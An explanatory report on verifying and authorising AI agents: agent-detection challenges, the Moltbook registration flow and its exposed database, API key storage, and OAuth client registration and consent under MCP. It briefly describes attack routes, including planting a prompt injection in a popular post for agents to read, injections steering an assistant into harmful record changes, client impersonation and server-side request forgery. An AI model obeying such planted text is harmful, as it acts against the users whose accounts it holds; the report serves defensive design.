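The challenge in *Proof-of-Agentness* used an average of 1,647 tokens, counting both the report and the answer. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, one pass costs the applicant about $0.0033, and a million passes cost about $3,300. The service spends far less, because creating a challenge and checking the answer takes about 328 microseconds, or roughly five and a half minutes of computing for a million.

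The test also puts a price on junk requests. The manager would hardly notice a third of a cent and a few seconds' delay, but somebody opening a million trial accounts would face a substantial bill.

Smaller spam campaigns would still be cheap. On 31 January 2026, before Moltbook had its challenge, two accounts flooded the site with 7,179 spam posts, 4,999 of them in a single minute, according to 10a Labs. If every post had required a Proof-of-Agentness challenge, the campaign would have cost about $24 more. That might deter a prankster, but probably not a scammer who expected to make money.

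The cost per request falls further if one pass covers many requests. A client could use a model to pass the challenge and then send 1,000 requests by script, which would cost about $3.30 per million requests. Xu and Li recommend limiting each pass to one client and certain operations, with an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. More frequent challenges keep the cost per request higher, but honest agents have to pay it too.

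There are simpler ways to make junk harder to produce. Proof-of-work, which dates from the 1990s, makes each client do a calculation that takes substantial computation but that the server can check with little, and it doesn't require a language model. Limiting requests per account may work better still, provided that accounts are hard to obtain.

### Who is using the model

Neither test can distinguish an agent from a script that calls a model just to get through the challenge. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, a script that can act, remember and get its reasoning from a model scores ⟨1, 1, 1⟩ and counts as an agent. *Proof-of-Agentness* also treats such a script's pass as legitimate, because a model took part. Both positions are consistent, but neither test lets a service admit only agents that use a model throughout their work.

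A person could also relay the challenge to a model. Xu and colleagues argue that any human step would exceed the time limit, but they did not test this. The models in the later study typically answered in 1.4 to 6.1 seconds, which would leave the person about nine seconds or more of a 15-second limit. The limit can't be much shorter, because Claude Code itself needed a median of 7.1 seconds and sometimes took more than 15.

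A genuine agent may still be doing exactly what a person tells it to. Fortune (2026) reported that there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had made a given Moltbook post. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to estimate the human share from the timing of posts. Moltbook agents usually wake on a schedule, so an agent should post at fairly regular intervals unless its owner keeps prompting it. To measure regularity, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between each account's posts by the average gap.

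Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classifies 15.3% as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (scores above 1.0). These categories are rough, because a simple script on a timer would also look autonomous. The data cover the fortnight in which Moltbook introduced its challenge, so they can't show whether the challenge made a difference. But an agent whose owner dictates every post could pass it as easily as any other agent.

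Likewise, the manager's assistant could pass with a perfect score, even after a prompt injection, and so could an agent working for a competitor that wants to copy the customer list.

### Signed requests

Under Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, the company that runs an agent creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one private and registers the other publicly. Its software signs each web request with the private key, and the service receiving the request checks the signature against the public key. Cloudflare's Signed agents programme uses signatures to recognise agent traffic.

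A valid signature shows whose agent sent the request, or at least whose key signed it. It doesn't show that a language model was involved, because the same company could sign requests from a fixed script. Signatures also can't identify agents whose operators choose not to sign. Perplexity, for example, chose not to identify Comet's agent to Amazon and could also have left its requests unsigned.

A signature from the agent provider would probably be more useful to the database company than a passed challenge. The company would know which provider to contact if the assistant damaged the customer's record, and it could check the signature without using any model tokens. It would still need other evidence that the manager had authorised the change.

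Xu and Li propose combining both kinds of evidence in an AgentScore from 0 to 100. A service would set a minimum score for each operation and also apply its usual access controls. A client scores 100 if it passes a challenge or has a verified signature, although Xu and Li argue that a signature doesn't prove that a model took part. Otherwise, the score is the classifier's estimated probability that the client is an agent, multiplied by 100. A service using this formula would have to record the reason for each score, because a 100 could come from a signed script or from an agent whose operator nobody can identify.

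## Registering for an API key

Unlike a passed challenge or a provider's signature, an API key lets the database company identify whose customer records a request concerns. The company issues each key to one account and can look up that account whenever somebody presents the key.

### From request to working key

A key usually goes through five steps:

1. A person or program asks for a key and gives some details, such as a name and an email address.
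2. The service creates an account record with an identifier, an owner and a status, such as "pending" or "active".
3. The service generates a long random secret and sends it to the caller.
4. The service stores a hash of the secret and discards the secret itself.
5. The caller sends the key with every request. The service hashes it, finds the record with the same hash, and checks that the account is active and may do what the request asks.

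Storing only the hash protects customers if somebody steals the database. A stolen hash doesn't work as a key, because the service would hash it again and find no match. The thief also has no realistic chance of guessing the original key if it is random enough. A key with 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a thief trying a trillion a second would need about 5 × 10¹⁸ years to get through half of them.

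A service that stores only hashes of its API keys can't show a customer the same key twice. Helius, which sells access to the Solana blockchain, tells people to copy a new key from its dashboard immediately because they won't be able to see it again. But Helius says in its instructions for agents that an agent that signs up a second time gets its existing key back, so it presumably stored keys in a recoverable form, at least when it wrote those instructions. A company can encrypt recoverable keys, but a thief who gets both the database and the decryption key has every customer's API key.

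### Copying a key or signing up alone

If the manager creates the key herself on the database company's developer page, the company can record which employee created it, and the key belongs to her employer's account from the start. She then pastes it into the assistant's settings, but the database company can't see where she pasted it or who else has a copy.

Some services let an agent do all this without a browser. At the messaging company Bird, an agent's first command creates an account and makes Bird email a six-digit code. The second command submits the code and returns a one-time ticket, and the third uses the ticket to create an organisation and a workspace. The agent can't create these until a person or program has read the email.

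Signing up alone would not help with the manager's errand, because the assistant would get a working key to a new, empty account, and the customer record is in her employer's account. Someone with rights over that account would still have to connect the assistant to it. Self-registration works better where a newcomer needs nothing from an existing account, as on Moltbook.

### How an agent joins Moltbook

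An agent registers on Moltbook by sending a name and a description, with no credential required. It receives an API key, a claim link and a verification code, according to *Moltbook Registration*, a guide from Hashgraph Online, a directory that signs agents up to Moltbook. The account stays pending until a person opens the link and posts the code on X. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) adds that the person also verifies an email address.

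| Step | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends a name and description | A program can reach Moltbook's server | Who runs the program, and whether it uses a language model |
| Moltbook issues a key | Whoever uses the key later has a copy of it | Whether that is the program that registered |
| A person verifies an email address | Somebody, or some program, can read the mailbox | Who owns the mailbox |
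| A person posts the code from an X account | Whoever controls the X account has the code | Whether that person runs the agent, and how many others they have claimed |

The X post is probably the most useful step, because it connects the agent to a public account that may have a history. But Li found that 18.3% of the agents that posted most regularly had an owner with no followers on X, as did 28.5% of those that posted most irregularly. Such an account may belong to a real person who rarely uses X, but it doesn't help anyone find that person.

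The claim also happens only once, so the owner can later replace the agent with a script, or type the posts by hand, and the same key will keep working. Moltbook later added a posting challenge, which tests something different. Services that follow auth.md use claim steps to connect agents to users.

Moltbook issues the key before anyone claims the agent, so its server has to check both the key and the claim. According to Hashgraph Online, an unclaimed agent gets error 401 with the message "Agent not yet claimed". Error 401 normally means a key is missing or wrong, so an agent that reads only the error code might register again and create a second unclaimed account. Hashgraph Online tells developers to expect the error and retry after the claim. Error 403, which Helius uses when a key is valid but blocked, would be clearer.

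### The exposed database

At the end of January 2026, days after Moltbook opened, the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that a database key was in the code that Moltbook sends to every visitor's browser. Supabase, which hosted the database, designs some keys to be public and relies on row-level security, rules about which rows each caller may read or change, but Moltbook had not set up those rules.

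The database contained about 4.75 million records, including API keys for 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Anyone with an agent's key could post and send messages as that agent, even if it had a high reputation on the site. Some agents had also sent each other OpenAI keys in private messages, so Moltbook's mistake exposed OpenAI accounts too.

Wiz could read the agents' keys directly, so Moltbook had not hashed them. Hashing would have protected the keys from someone who could only read the table. It would have done little to prevent unauthorised edits, because anyone could change existing posts without an agent's key. An attacker could have put a prompt injection into a popular post for thousands of agents to read.

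The same table contained claim tokens and verification codes, which also needed protection because a stranger who read them might be able to claim an agent before its owner did. A service can store them as hashes, make them expire, and delete them once somebody has claimed the agent.

Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. Moltbook closed the tables of agents and owners at 23:29 and the private messages at 00:13. Wiz then found that it could still edit posts, and Moltbook blocked this 13 minutes later. Moltbook made the last fix at 01:00. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly had found the fault independently, and 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* made the fault public.

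Closing the database didn't disable keys that somebody might already have copied. Moltbook therefore also reset every agent's key, and it stayed offline for about 44 hours, according to Li. Owners then had to give their agents the new keys by hand.

The reset seems to have favoured agents with attentive owners. Li treats irregular posting times as a sign of human prompting. In an early version of his study (7 February), he found them in 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, compared with 36.9% of all accounts. A later version, which required more posts per account, gave a larger overall share. The comparison may overstate the difference, because the outage left a long gap in the record of any account that posted both before and after it. Still, an agent running unattended would plausibly stay offline until its owner noticed.

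### One person, many agents

Wiz found only about 17,000 owners behind the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of roughly 88 each. Nothing limited how many agents one person could register, so a simple script could have created millions.

The average of 88 probably misrepresents the typical owner. Registration needs no owner, so a script may have created some of the 1.5 million accounts without anyone ever claiming them. Many accounts also showed no visible activity. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces a homepage that advertised more than 2.8 million agents. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found 175,036 that had posted or commented by 29 March, about 6% of the advertised number. The true share is somewhat higher because the researchers could not collect every comment.

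A few accounts could still dominate the site. Li attributes four of them to a single operator, because when two or more commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. The four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4% of all those he collected. Almost all of their comments with readable timestamps date from 5 February, two days after Moltbook restarted with new keys.

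Zerhoudi and colleagues found a limit of 100 comments a day in Moltbook's instruction files from 31 January, but saw no effect in the data. The four accounts averaged more than 29,000 comments each on 5 February, so the server evidently wasn't enforcing the limit, at least for them. An agent that follows its instructions might respect a written limit, but a script designed to flood the site will ignore it.

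On 8 February, Moltbook restricted new agents to three posts, 20 comments and one new community in their first 24 hours. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that average first-day activity fell by 88%, from 32.91 actions per agent to 3.96. They take this as evidence that hard limits work on agents where advice does not.

The effect on the whole site was smaller, because the number of new agents in the researchers' figures rose from 24,478 to 68,629. Multiplying the averages by these numbers shows that total first-day actions fell by about 66%. Total first-day posts rose from about 93,000 to 245,000, since the average per agent hardly changed. The average after the change, 3.57 posts, was above the new limit of three, so either Moltbook didn't fully enforce the limit or the researchers measured the first day differently. The outage and the flood of comments came shortly before the change, so it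 is hard to say how much of the fall the limits caused.

A limit on each agent does little to restrain a person who can register another agent for free. Moltbook could instead count activity against the owner, restrict how many agents an owner may claim, and block unclaimed agents from doing anything. These limits would only be as strong as the check on owners, because someone who can open new X accounts cheaply can count as several owners.

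### Payment as a gate

Charging for registration makes it expensive to create accounts in bulk. Helius at first charged agents 1 USDC, a digital token worth one US dollar, plus a transaction fee of about 0.001 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. The agent creates a wallet, which is a pair of linked cryptographic keys used to hold and send tokens, and someone funds it. The agent then runs a sign-up command that sends the payment and returns an API key. Helius estimates that this takes about 30 seconds.

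The wallet's signature on the payment shows that a person or program with control of the wallet sent the money. It doesn't identify anyone or show that a person agreed to let this agent open an account, so Helius seems too generous in describing the signature as "the consent".

Helius has since raised the price to $10 and now requires an email address and a first and last name from every new customer. Its documentation now says that the wallet "is only used to pay". The higher price is a stronger deterrent, and the email address lets Helius contact the customer. But an agent can type in any name, so a service that needs a real name has to check it against something else.

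The price determines how much protection the payment gives. Registering 1.5 million agents would cost $1.5 million at Helius's original price and $15 million at the new one. Mobula's *x402 Create API key* sets a price of $0.001 for an agent's key, so 1.5 million keys would cost $1,500. Mobula, which sells blockchain data, also has a separate subscription step, so agents may have to pay for more than the key. A $0.001 charge might discourage someone from creating keys for no reason, but it would do little to deter a spammer.

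Even a $10 fee deters only people who expect an account to be worth less than that. It may also be a bigger obstacle to a student trying out an agent than to a criminal with a profitable scheme. Helius softens this for honest customers by including 1,000,000 credits for its service. In its guide for agents, Helius also mentioned a free tier for people who sign up in a browser, and the fee does nothing to prevent abuse of that tier.

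A payment would give the database company very little of the information it needs for the manager's update, because a new wallet would have no connection to her employer's existing account there.

### Limiting the harm from a key

A key with full access to the employer's account would let the assistant correct the phone number, but it would also let the assistant, or anyone who copied the key, export or delete the customer list. The database company can reduce this risk with scopes, which are named permissions attached to a credential. A key that can read and edit customer records but not export them is safer and still enough for the manager's errand. But somebody has to choose the scopes, and a hurried person may tick every box to avoid an error later.

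Helius API keys have no scheduled expiry, so they work until the customer deletes them or Helius suspends the project. This is convenient for agents that run unattended, but a key that someone leaked two years ago and forgot about may still give access to the account.

Kirk (2026), in *Agents run amok*, argues that agents should not have continuing access to long-lived secrets. He wants an intermediary to give each agent short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, on behalf of a real user. Kirk works for Okta, which sells identity software, but the Moltbook breach supports his point because tokens that lasted an hour would have expired long before the site came back. The intermediary still needs a lasting secret to prove its identity, but that secret stays where the agent can't read it.

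A service that keeps long-lived keys should at least make them easy to replace. Helius's guide describes rotating a key by deleting it in the dashboard and creating another, and it includes no command that lets software revoke a key. Deleting the old key first interrupts any agent that uses it, so it is safer to create the new key, switch the agent to it, check that it works and then delete the old one. If a key is known to be stolen, though, the customer should delete it immediately and accept the interruption.

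Each agent should have its own key. If the manager's assistant shares a key with the company's billing software, the database company can't tell from its logs which of them changed a phone number, and revoking the key would stop both. Separate keys solve both problems, but they mean more secrets to store and replace. Helius recommends separate keys for development, testing and live systems, and the same reasoning applies to agents.

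Helius also lets customers restrict a key to certain network addresses. This is useful for a program on the customer's own server, but less so for an assistant that runs on its provider's servers, where thousands of other users' assistants may share the same addresses. Proof-of-possession tokens, which require the caller to prove that it also holds a private key, address the problem more directly.

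A rate limit slows down somebody who is misusing a key, but a per-minute limit can still allow a lot of misuse in a day. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* reports that Moltbook later set a limit of about 100 requests a minute, which allows about 144,000 a day. With a similar limit at the database company, a thief could copy that many customer records in a day, even if each request returned only one. A daily limit would be better for an assistant that normally changes a few records, and a second limit on the whole account would stop a customer from getting a larger allowance by creating more keys.

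### Keeping keys out of prompts and logs

Agents can reveal API keys in what they write. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found 572 strings that looked like API keys in Moltbook posts and comments by 101 agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues searched a larger collection and found only 26 matches for general API keys and for keys to Amazon, GitHub, Google and Stripe. The counts presumably differ because the searches used different patterns, and some matches may be examples or made up. Zerhoudi and colleagues could not confirm that any key still worked, though owners may have revoked some before the test. The number of working keys that agents have published is therefore unknown.

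Configuration files are another weak point. Many Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers and connect to their email, calendars and other accounts. Kirk reports that O'Reilly found OpenClaw control panels that their owners had accidentally left open to the internet, exposing API keys, other credentials and entire conversation histories.

The design of an API can make leaks more likely. Helius's sign-up command returns the new key as text, so if the model runs the command and reads the reply, the key enters the conversation and any saved copies of that conversation. Helius also requires customers to put the key in the web address of each request. Servers often log full addresses, so the key gets copied into logs that people may not think of as containing secrets. To save time when sending transactions, Helius offers some regional addresses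 without encryption, and anyone able to watch the traffic to them could read the key.

The database company could avoid most of this by accepting keys only in an encrypted request's header, a part of the message that logging software usually omits or can easily mask. The agent provider could store the key outside the model's reach and have ordinary software attach it to each request. The model would request a change to a record and receive only the result. A prompt injection could then not make the assistant reveal the key, but it could still make the assistant request a harmful change that the key allowed.

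## How client software identifies itself to an authorisation server

An API key links a request to a customer's account but doesn't identify the program that sent the request. With OAuth, that program, called the client, has to identify itself at the start. In the manager's errand, the client is her assistant.

OAuth usually begins when the client opens the authorisation server's sign-in page in the user's browser. The user signs in and sees a consent page, which might ask whether a client named "Sales Assistant" may edit customer records. If the user agrees, the server attaches a one-time code to a redirect address, which should belong to the client, and sends the browser there. The client then exchanges the code for an access token.

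The server therefore needs a name to show on the consent page and a redirect address for the authorisation code. *Evolving OAuth Client Registration in the Model Context Protocol*, a post on the protocol's blog (Carleton, 2025), explains why the server must be able to trust both. A malicious program could appear on the consent page as Claude Desktop, and a user who meant to connect Anthropic's app would give a stranger access to her account.

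OAuth begins with the client_id, an identifier that nobody has yet verified, and ties any later authentication to it, as Richer and Parecki explain in *Pushed Client Registration* (2025). The server can't authenticate the client at this stage because the authorisation request comes through the user's browser.

Developers have traditionally obtained a client_id by registering with each service in advance. This suits an app that connects to a few well-known services, but an agent's user may choose a service that the agent's developer has never heard of. Carleton and Parecki (2025), in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, add that the service may not exist yet when the developer releases the client. If 50 assistants each had to register with 5,000 services, that would take 250,000 registrations.

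Some services accept calls without identifying the caller. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet, of which 40.6% let callers use their tools without authentication. Most of those they examined were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's customer-record system, where anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including phone numbers.

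### Pre-registration

With pre-registration, someone at the agent provider gives the database company the assistant's name and redirect addresses before any customer uses the assistant. The company can review the application, then issue a client_id and perhaps a secret. When the assistant starts a sign-in, the authorisation server looks up the client_id and compares the redirect address with those on file.

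A client that runs on its provider's servers can keep a shared secret confidential, but a desktop app can't, because everyone who installs the app has a copy of everything in it. The OpenID Foundation (2026) lists signed tokens and client certificates as alternatives to a shared secret, but both depend on a private key that the client must also protect.

Under the Model Context Protocol rules, a developer can build the client_id into the app, or the app can ask its user to register an OAuth client and enter the details. With the second option, the manager would have to register on the database company's developer page, which is a lot of work for one phone number.

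The client must also record which authorisation server issued its credentials and use them only with that server, so that it doesn't send a secret to a different one. If the database company moves to a new authorisation server, the assistant should report an error instead of trying its old credentials there.

### Dynamic Client Registration

Dynamic Client Registration (DCR) automates the paperwork. Richer, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Dynamic Client Registration Protocol*, define a request in which the client sends its details and a reply that contains an identifier and the details the server has recorded. For the assistant, it would work like this:

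1. The assistant finds the registration address in the authorisation server's published settings.
2. It sends its name, its redirect addresses and the type of application it is.
3. The server checks the details against its own rules, stores them and returns a new client_id.
4. The assistant starts the sign-in with that client_id, and the server compares the redirect address with the stored ones.

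Some servers apply different redirect rules to websites and desktop apps. If a desktop app doesn't state its application type, such a server will treat it as a website and may reject its redirect address. MCP clients must now state the type, which should prevent this error.

Open registration doesn't establish who is behind a client. Any program can register under the name "Sales Assistant", and South warns that the server ends up with many anonymous clients that it can't trace to an accountable developer or organisation.

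Registration records also accumulate. Carleton notes that the same app on a Windows computer and a Mac creates two registrations. If 10,000 people each used the assistant on two computers, the database company would have 20,000 records for one product. Deleting old records is awkward too, because the client then has to be told that its client_id no longer works. The server can't safely send the browser back with an error, since it no longer has a trusted redirect address.

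An open registration endpoint accepts requests from clients that have no credentials yet, so anyone can add records to the server's database. An attacker could fill it with junk registrations. The server's operator can limit the rate of registrations or restrict which hosts may register, but strict limits may also turn away legitimate clients.

Many companies have never offered DCR. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports that only 27 of 660 authorisation-server endpoints (4%) supported it, but does not explain how the company chose the 660. Zhou and colleagues found that 1,118 of the 2,428 MCP servers that used OAuth (46%) advertised a registration endpoint. The figures probably differ because the first counts authorisation servers and the second counts MCP servers. Obsidian Security explains that many companies put an MCP server with its own DCR in front of an older authorisation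 server that lacks it. Some advertised endpoints also did not work, as 50 of those that Zhou and colleagues tried to test returned a "not found" error.

Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers in detail and found flaws in dynamic client registration (DCR) in 96.6% of them. The flaws were accepting any redirect address from an anonymous client and accepting a client_id that the server had never issued. The second is a bug that a server can fix by looking up every client_id. The first is close to how open registration normally works, so the high figure may reflect the registration method more than careless programming. The sample included only servers that offered DCR and let the researchers complete a sign-in.

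A server can restrict redirect addresses when clients register, for example to approved domains. Square, the payments company, did this after researchers reported that its MCP server accepted any address. But the new rule applied only to new clients, and Obsidian Security found that clients registered before the fix could still exploit the weakness. A service that tightens its rules also needs to recheck existing registrations.

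### Client ID Metadata Documents

A Client ID Metadata Document (CIMD) removes the registration step. The agent provider publishes a short file about the client, and the file's web address serves as the client_id. The assistant's file might look like this:

```json
{
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "client_name": "Sales Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://assistant.example/callback"]
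}
```

The sign-in then goes as follows:

1. The assistant opens the database company's sign-in page in the manager's browser. The request contains the file's address as the client_id, along with a redirect address.
2. The manager signs in, and the authorisation server fetches the file.
3. The server checks that the client_id inside the file is identical to the address it fetched.
4. It checks that the redirect address in the request is on the file's list.
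5. It shows the consent page and, if the manager agrees, sends the code to the redirect address.

*OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), a draft internet standard, sets out the detailed rules. The server must compare the identifiers character by character, so an address with the standard port number written out doesn't match the same address without it, even though both lead to the same page. If the server can't fetch the file or finds it invalid, it must not send the browser on to the client, and it should tell the user about the error.

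Requiring the client_id to match the file's address prevents another site from passing off a copy of the file as its own. The copy would still contain the original address, so the check would fail. If the copier changed the client_id to match the new site, the server would treat it as a different client.

Matching the redirect address protects the code. The file is public, so a stranger can put the assistant's client_id in a request, but the server will send the code only to an address on the list. In this example, that address belongs to the agent provider.

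The file can't contain a secret, but it can include a public key or a link to one. The client then signs its token request with the matching private key. If the file declares this method and the server supports it, the server must require the signature. A client without a key depends on the redirect check and the other safeguards in the OAuth exchange.

GitLab's *Implement Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD) for MCP Authorization (SEP-991)* describes the practical benefit to a company that runs a server: every copy of Claude Desktop shares one file, so GitLab has no registration database to maintain. The assistant's 20,000 registrations would also become one file. The server can keep a temporary copy of the file, for which Carleton and Parecki recommend a maximum of 24 hours. Keeping a copy longer saves work, but if the agent provider removes a compromised redirect address, the server may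 keep accepting that address until the copy expires.

### The order of preference in MCP

The first Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, in November 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers. The March 2025 revision introduced OAuth and recommended Dynamic Client Registration (DCR). The November 2025 revision made DCR optional and recommended Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD) instead.

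Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration*, part of the specification of 28 July 2026, gives the following order for a client that supports every method:

1. Use pre-registered details if the client has them for this server.
2. Use CIMD if the authorisation server advertises support for it.
3. Use DCR if the server offers a registration endpoint.
4. Ask the user to enter the client's details.

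The same revision deprecated DCR, so it still works but new software should not adopt it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), the maintainers could remove it at the earliest in the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027. They have kept it so far because some authorisation servers don't support CIMD. Soon after the November 2025 revision, Obsidian Security found that only 3 of 78 MCP authorisation servers supported CIMD. More may have added it since, but a client that dropped DCR then would have been unable to register itself with many services.

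A malicious client can ignore the order. If the database company offers both CIMD and open DCR, the client can choose DCR and register under any name. To prevent this, the company would need to close or restrict its registration endpoint.

### What a web address proves

When the CIMD checks succeed, the database company knows that whoever controls the web address published this file and listed this redirect address. The file doesn't show that its publisher is honest, because anyone can buy a domain and publish a valid file with "Claude Desktop" as the client's name and a copy of Anthropic's logo.

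The server should therefore show the manager the hostname, the part of the web address that identifies the site. She may realise something is wrong if the hostname is unfamiliar, but she would have to notice it and know which one to expect. Parecki and Smith also suggest that the company could display names and logos only for clients it has reviewed, add a warning when a domain is new, or require the redirect address to be on the same site as the file.

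Another suggestion is to show an extra warning to the first 100 people who authorise a client. The company should probably count only established customers, because otherwise somebody could use up the warnings with new accounts.

A list of approved domains gives the company the most control, and Carleton and Parecki expect many MCP server operators to want one. As with pre-registration, someone must decide which domains to trust, but the agent provider doesn't have to apply to each service. Large companies may prefer to approve clients one at a time, which they can do by registering each client's CIMD address in advance. They can still use the public key in the file at that address to authenticate the client.

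Control of an address can also pass to someone else. If the agent provider lets its domain expire, the next owner could publish a file at the same address and take over the assistant's identity. A server that detects a new key or redirect address can revoke existing tokens or ask users to consent again. It would need to allow for legitimate changes, because careful providers replace their keys from time to time.

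The file is the same for all of the assistant's users, so it can't show that the manager gave the assistant a job. She still has to sign in and consent, or her agent provider has to vouch for her in a signed statement such as an ID-JAG.

### Local programs that share an address

CIMD offers less protection when the client runs on the user's own computer. A desktop app often receives its code at a localhost address, which points to the same computer, and any program on that computer may be able to listen there. Carleton and Parecki acknowledge that a malicious program could present the real app's client_id and receive the code at the app's usual local address. The server would fetch the real app's file and show its name, because it has no check on which local program sent the request.

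PKCE, an OAuth safeguard that ties an authorisation code to the program that started the request, doesn't fix this, because the malicious program started the request. DCR has the same weakness. But the attacker must first get a malicious program running on the user's computer and then get her to consent, which is harder than sending her a link.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires authorisation servers to display the redirect hostname clearly. It also recommends an extra warning when a client lists only localhost addresses. Some of the servers that Zhou and colleagues tested did not show the redirect address. Even a good warning has limited value, because users of the genuine app see it too and may learn to ignore it.

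A stronger fix makes the app prove its identity. The user signs in to the agent provider, whose server then issues a short-lived signed statement that the authorisation server can verify with the provider's public key. To impersonate the app, a malicious program would have to compromise the provider's server or get through its sign-in. Carleton and Parecki warn that such a program might still relay requests to the real signing service.

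Phone makers offer tools that help prove an app is genuine, such as Apple's DeviceCheck and Google's Play Integrity, but these aren't available everywhere. In 2025, Carleton described similar checks by desktop operating systems as future work. If the manager's assistant runs on its provider's servers and receives codes at the provider's own web address, it avoids the localhost problem.

### Fetching files from strangers

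With CIMD, the authorisation server has to fetch a web address supplied by a client it may know nothing about. Without further checks, a malicious client could supply the address of an internal administration page at the database company that the server can reach but outsiders can't. This attack is called server-side request forgery. The MCP specification advises server developers to consider the risk and refers them to the CIMD draft, which has firmer rules.

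| Danger | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| The address leads to the server itself or a private network | Refuse to fetch from the ranges of network addresses set aside for special uses |
| A harmless-looking address forwards the server to an internal page | Do not follow redirects automatically |
| The file is enormous | Stop reading at a limit, with 5 kilobytes recommended |
| A logo or key listed in the file has a dangerous address | Apply the same network restrictions to those addresses |

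A domain name can also point to a safe address when the server checks it, then to an internal one when the server fetches the file. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, recommends reusing the result of the first lookup for the fetch. This advice is about fetches by MCP clients, but it applies equally well to authorisation servers.

Carleton and Parecki recommend fetching the file only after the user has signed in, so that anonymous visitors can't trigger fetches. They also advise time limits and a cap on the number of fetches. An attacker could still try to make many authorisation servers flood another website with requests, but they think this unlikely because the attacker would use about as much bandwidth on each request as it sends to the target.

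Fetching the file also reduces privacy slightly. If the database company fetched the assistant's file at every sign-in, the agent provider could see from its web logs when and how often people were connecting to that database. The company reveals less if it keeps a temporary copy of the file.

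## User consent through OAuth

A verified client_id shows the database company which program is asking for access. The company still has to find out whether the manager wants that program to work in her employer's account. With OAuth, the company asks her on a consent page.

### From refusal to token

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, part of the July 2026 specification, gives the full sequence. For the manager's errand it would work like this:

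1. The assistant sends a request to the database company's MCP server without a token. The server refuses with error 401 and gives the address of a short file about itself. It should also name the scope the request needs, such as `records:write`.
2. The assistant fetches the file, which names the authorisation server to use.
3. The assistant fetches the authorisation server's published settings, which include the addresses for signing in and for collecting tokens.
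4. The assistant identifies itself with a pre-registered client_id, a CIMD file or DCR.
5. The assistant opens the sign-in page in the manager's browser. The request states which scope it wants, which MCP server it wants to use and where to send the reply.
6. The manager signs in, sees the consent page and approves.
7. The authorisation server sends her browser to the redirect address with a one-time code.
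8. The assistant sends the code to the authorisation server and gets an access token.
9. The assistant repeats its first request with the token attached. The MCP server checks the token and carries out the request.

The manager can withdraw the assistant's access later without changing her password.

Existing software can use the same flow. Cloudflare keeps thousands of internal apps behind a login page, which blocked its employees' agents. Cloudflare's *Managed OAuth for Access* (2026) describes the product it built in response, which directs an agent to the authorisation server. The agent then registers itself and sends an employee to sign in and give consent.

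### Protecting the one-time code

The one-time code passes through the manager's browser, where another program might be able to read it. PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) makes a stolen code useless by itself. Before opening the browser, the assistant generates a long random secret, v, and computes its hash:

c = SHA-256(v)

The assistant sends only c with the sign-in request, and the authorisation server stores it with the code. To exchange the code for a token, the assistant must send v. The server hashes v and issues the token only if the result equals c. A program that copied the code and c would still lack v, and would have no practical way to work out a long random secret from its hash.

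MCP clients must use PKCE, and Model Context Protocol requires them to stop if the authorisation server's settings don't list support for it.

PKCE doesn't help if the assistant sends the code and v to the wrong server. An assistant may deal with dozens of authorisation servers, and a dishonest one could try to make it confuse two sign-ins. Under the July 2026 rules, the assistant therefore records the authorisation server's identifier before opening the browser and compares it with the identifier in the reply. If they differ, the assistant must discard the reply without displaying any error message it contains.

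This protection is still incomplete. The specification recommends that authorisation servers include the identifier but doesn't yet require it. A client will accept a reply without the identifier unless the server has advertised that it sends it.

### Limits on the token

A scope limits what the assistant can do with the token. The MCP server should name the scopes it needs when it refuses the first request. If it names none, the assistant requests every scope on the server's published list, because a general-purpose client usually can't determine which permissions a task requires.

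That fallback is reasonable if the list contains only the minimum scopes needed for basic use, as the specification intends. If the database company lists every scope it has, the manager will see a request for all of them even when she only wants to correct a phone number.

The audience restriction limits where the token works. Suppose the manager's employer uses one authorisation server for both the customer database and an expenses tool. To connect to the expenses tool, the assistant has to send it a token. Without the restriction, a dishonest operator of that tool could keep the token and use it to access the database.

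To prevent this, the assistant names the service it needs to access in both the sign-in request and the token request, and the authorisation server records that service as the token's audience. The database company's server must reject any token meant for another service. This protection works only if the authorisation server supports it, but MCP clients must name the service either way.

Neither limit restricts who can present the token. Unless the database company requires proof-of-possession tokens, a thief could use a stolen token there until it expires.

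### What the manager has approved

When the assistant presents its token, the database company knows that somebody signed in as the manager and approved this client for `records:write`, but not that she wanted one phone number changed, because the flow did not record that.

Suppose her employer has 40,000 customer records with 12 editable fields each. The scope covers all 480,000 values, but she asked the assistant to change only one. At one update a second, an assistant with an hour-long token could alter 3,600 records. The scope would also allow it to put the wrong number in the right record.

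The permission may last much longer than the task. An authorisation server can issue a refresh token, which a client exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user again. The manager's consent to one correction in March could therefore still be in effect in September. Under MCP, the authorisation server determines whether to issue refresh tokens, so the database company could refuse to issue them for write access.

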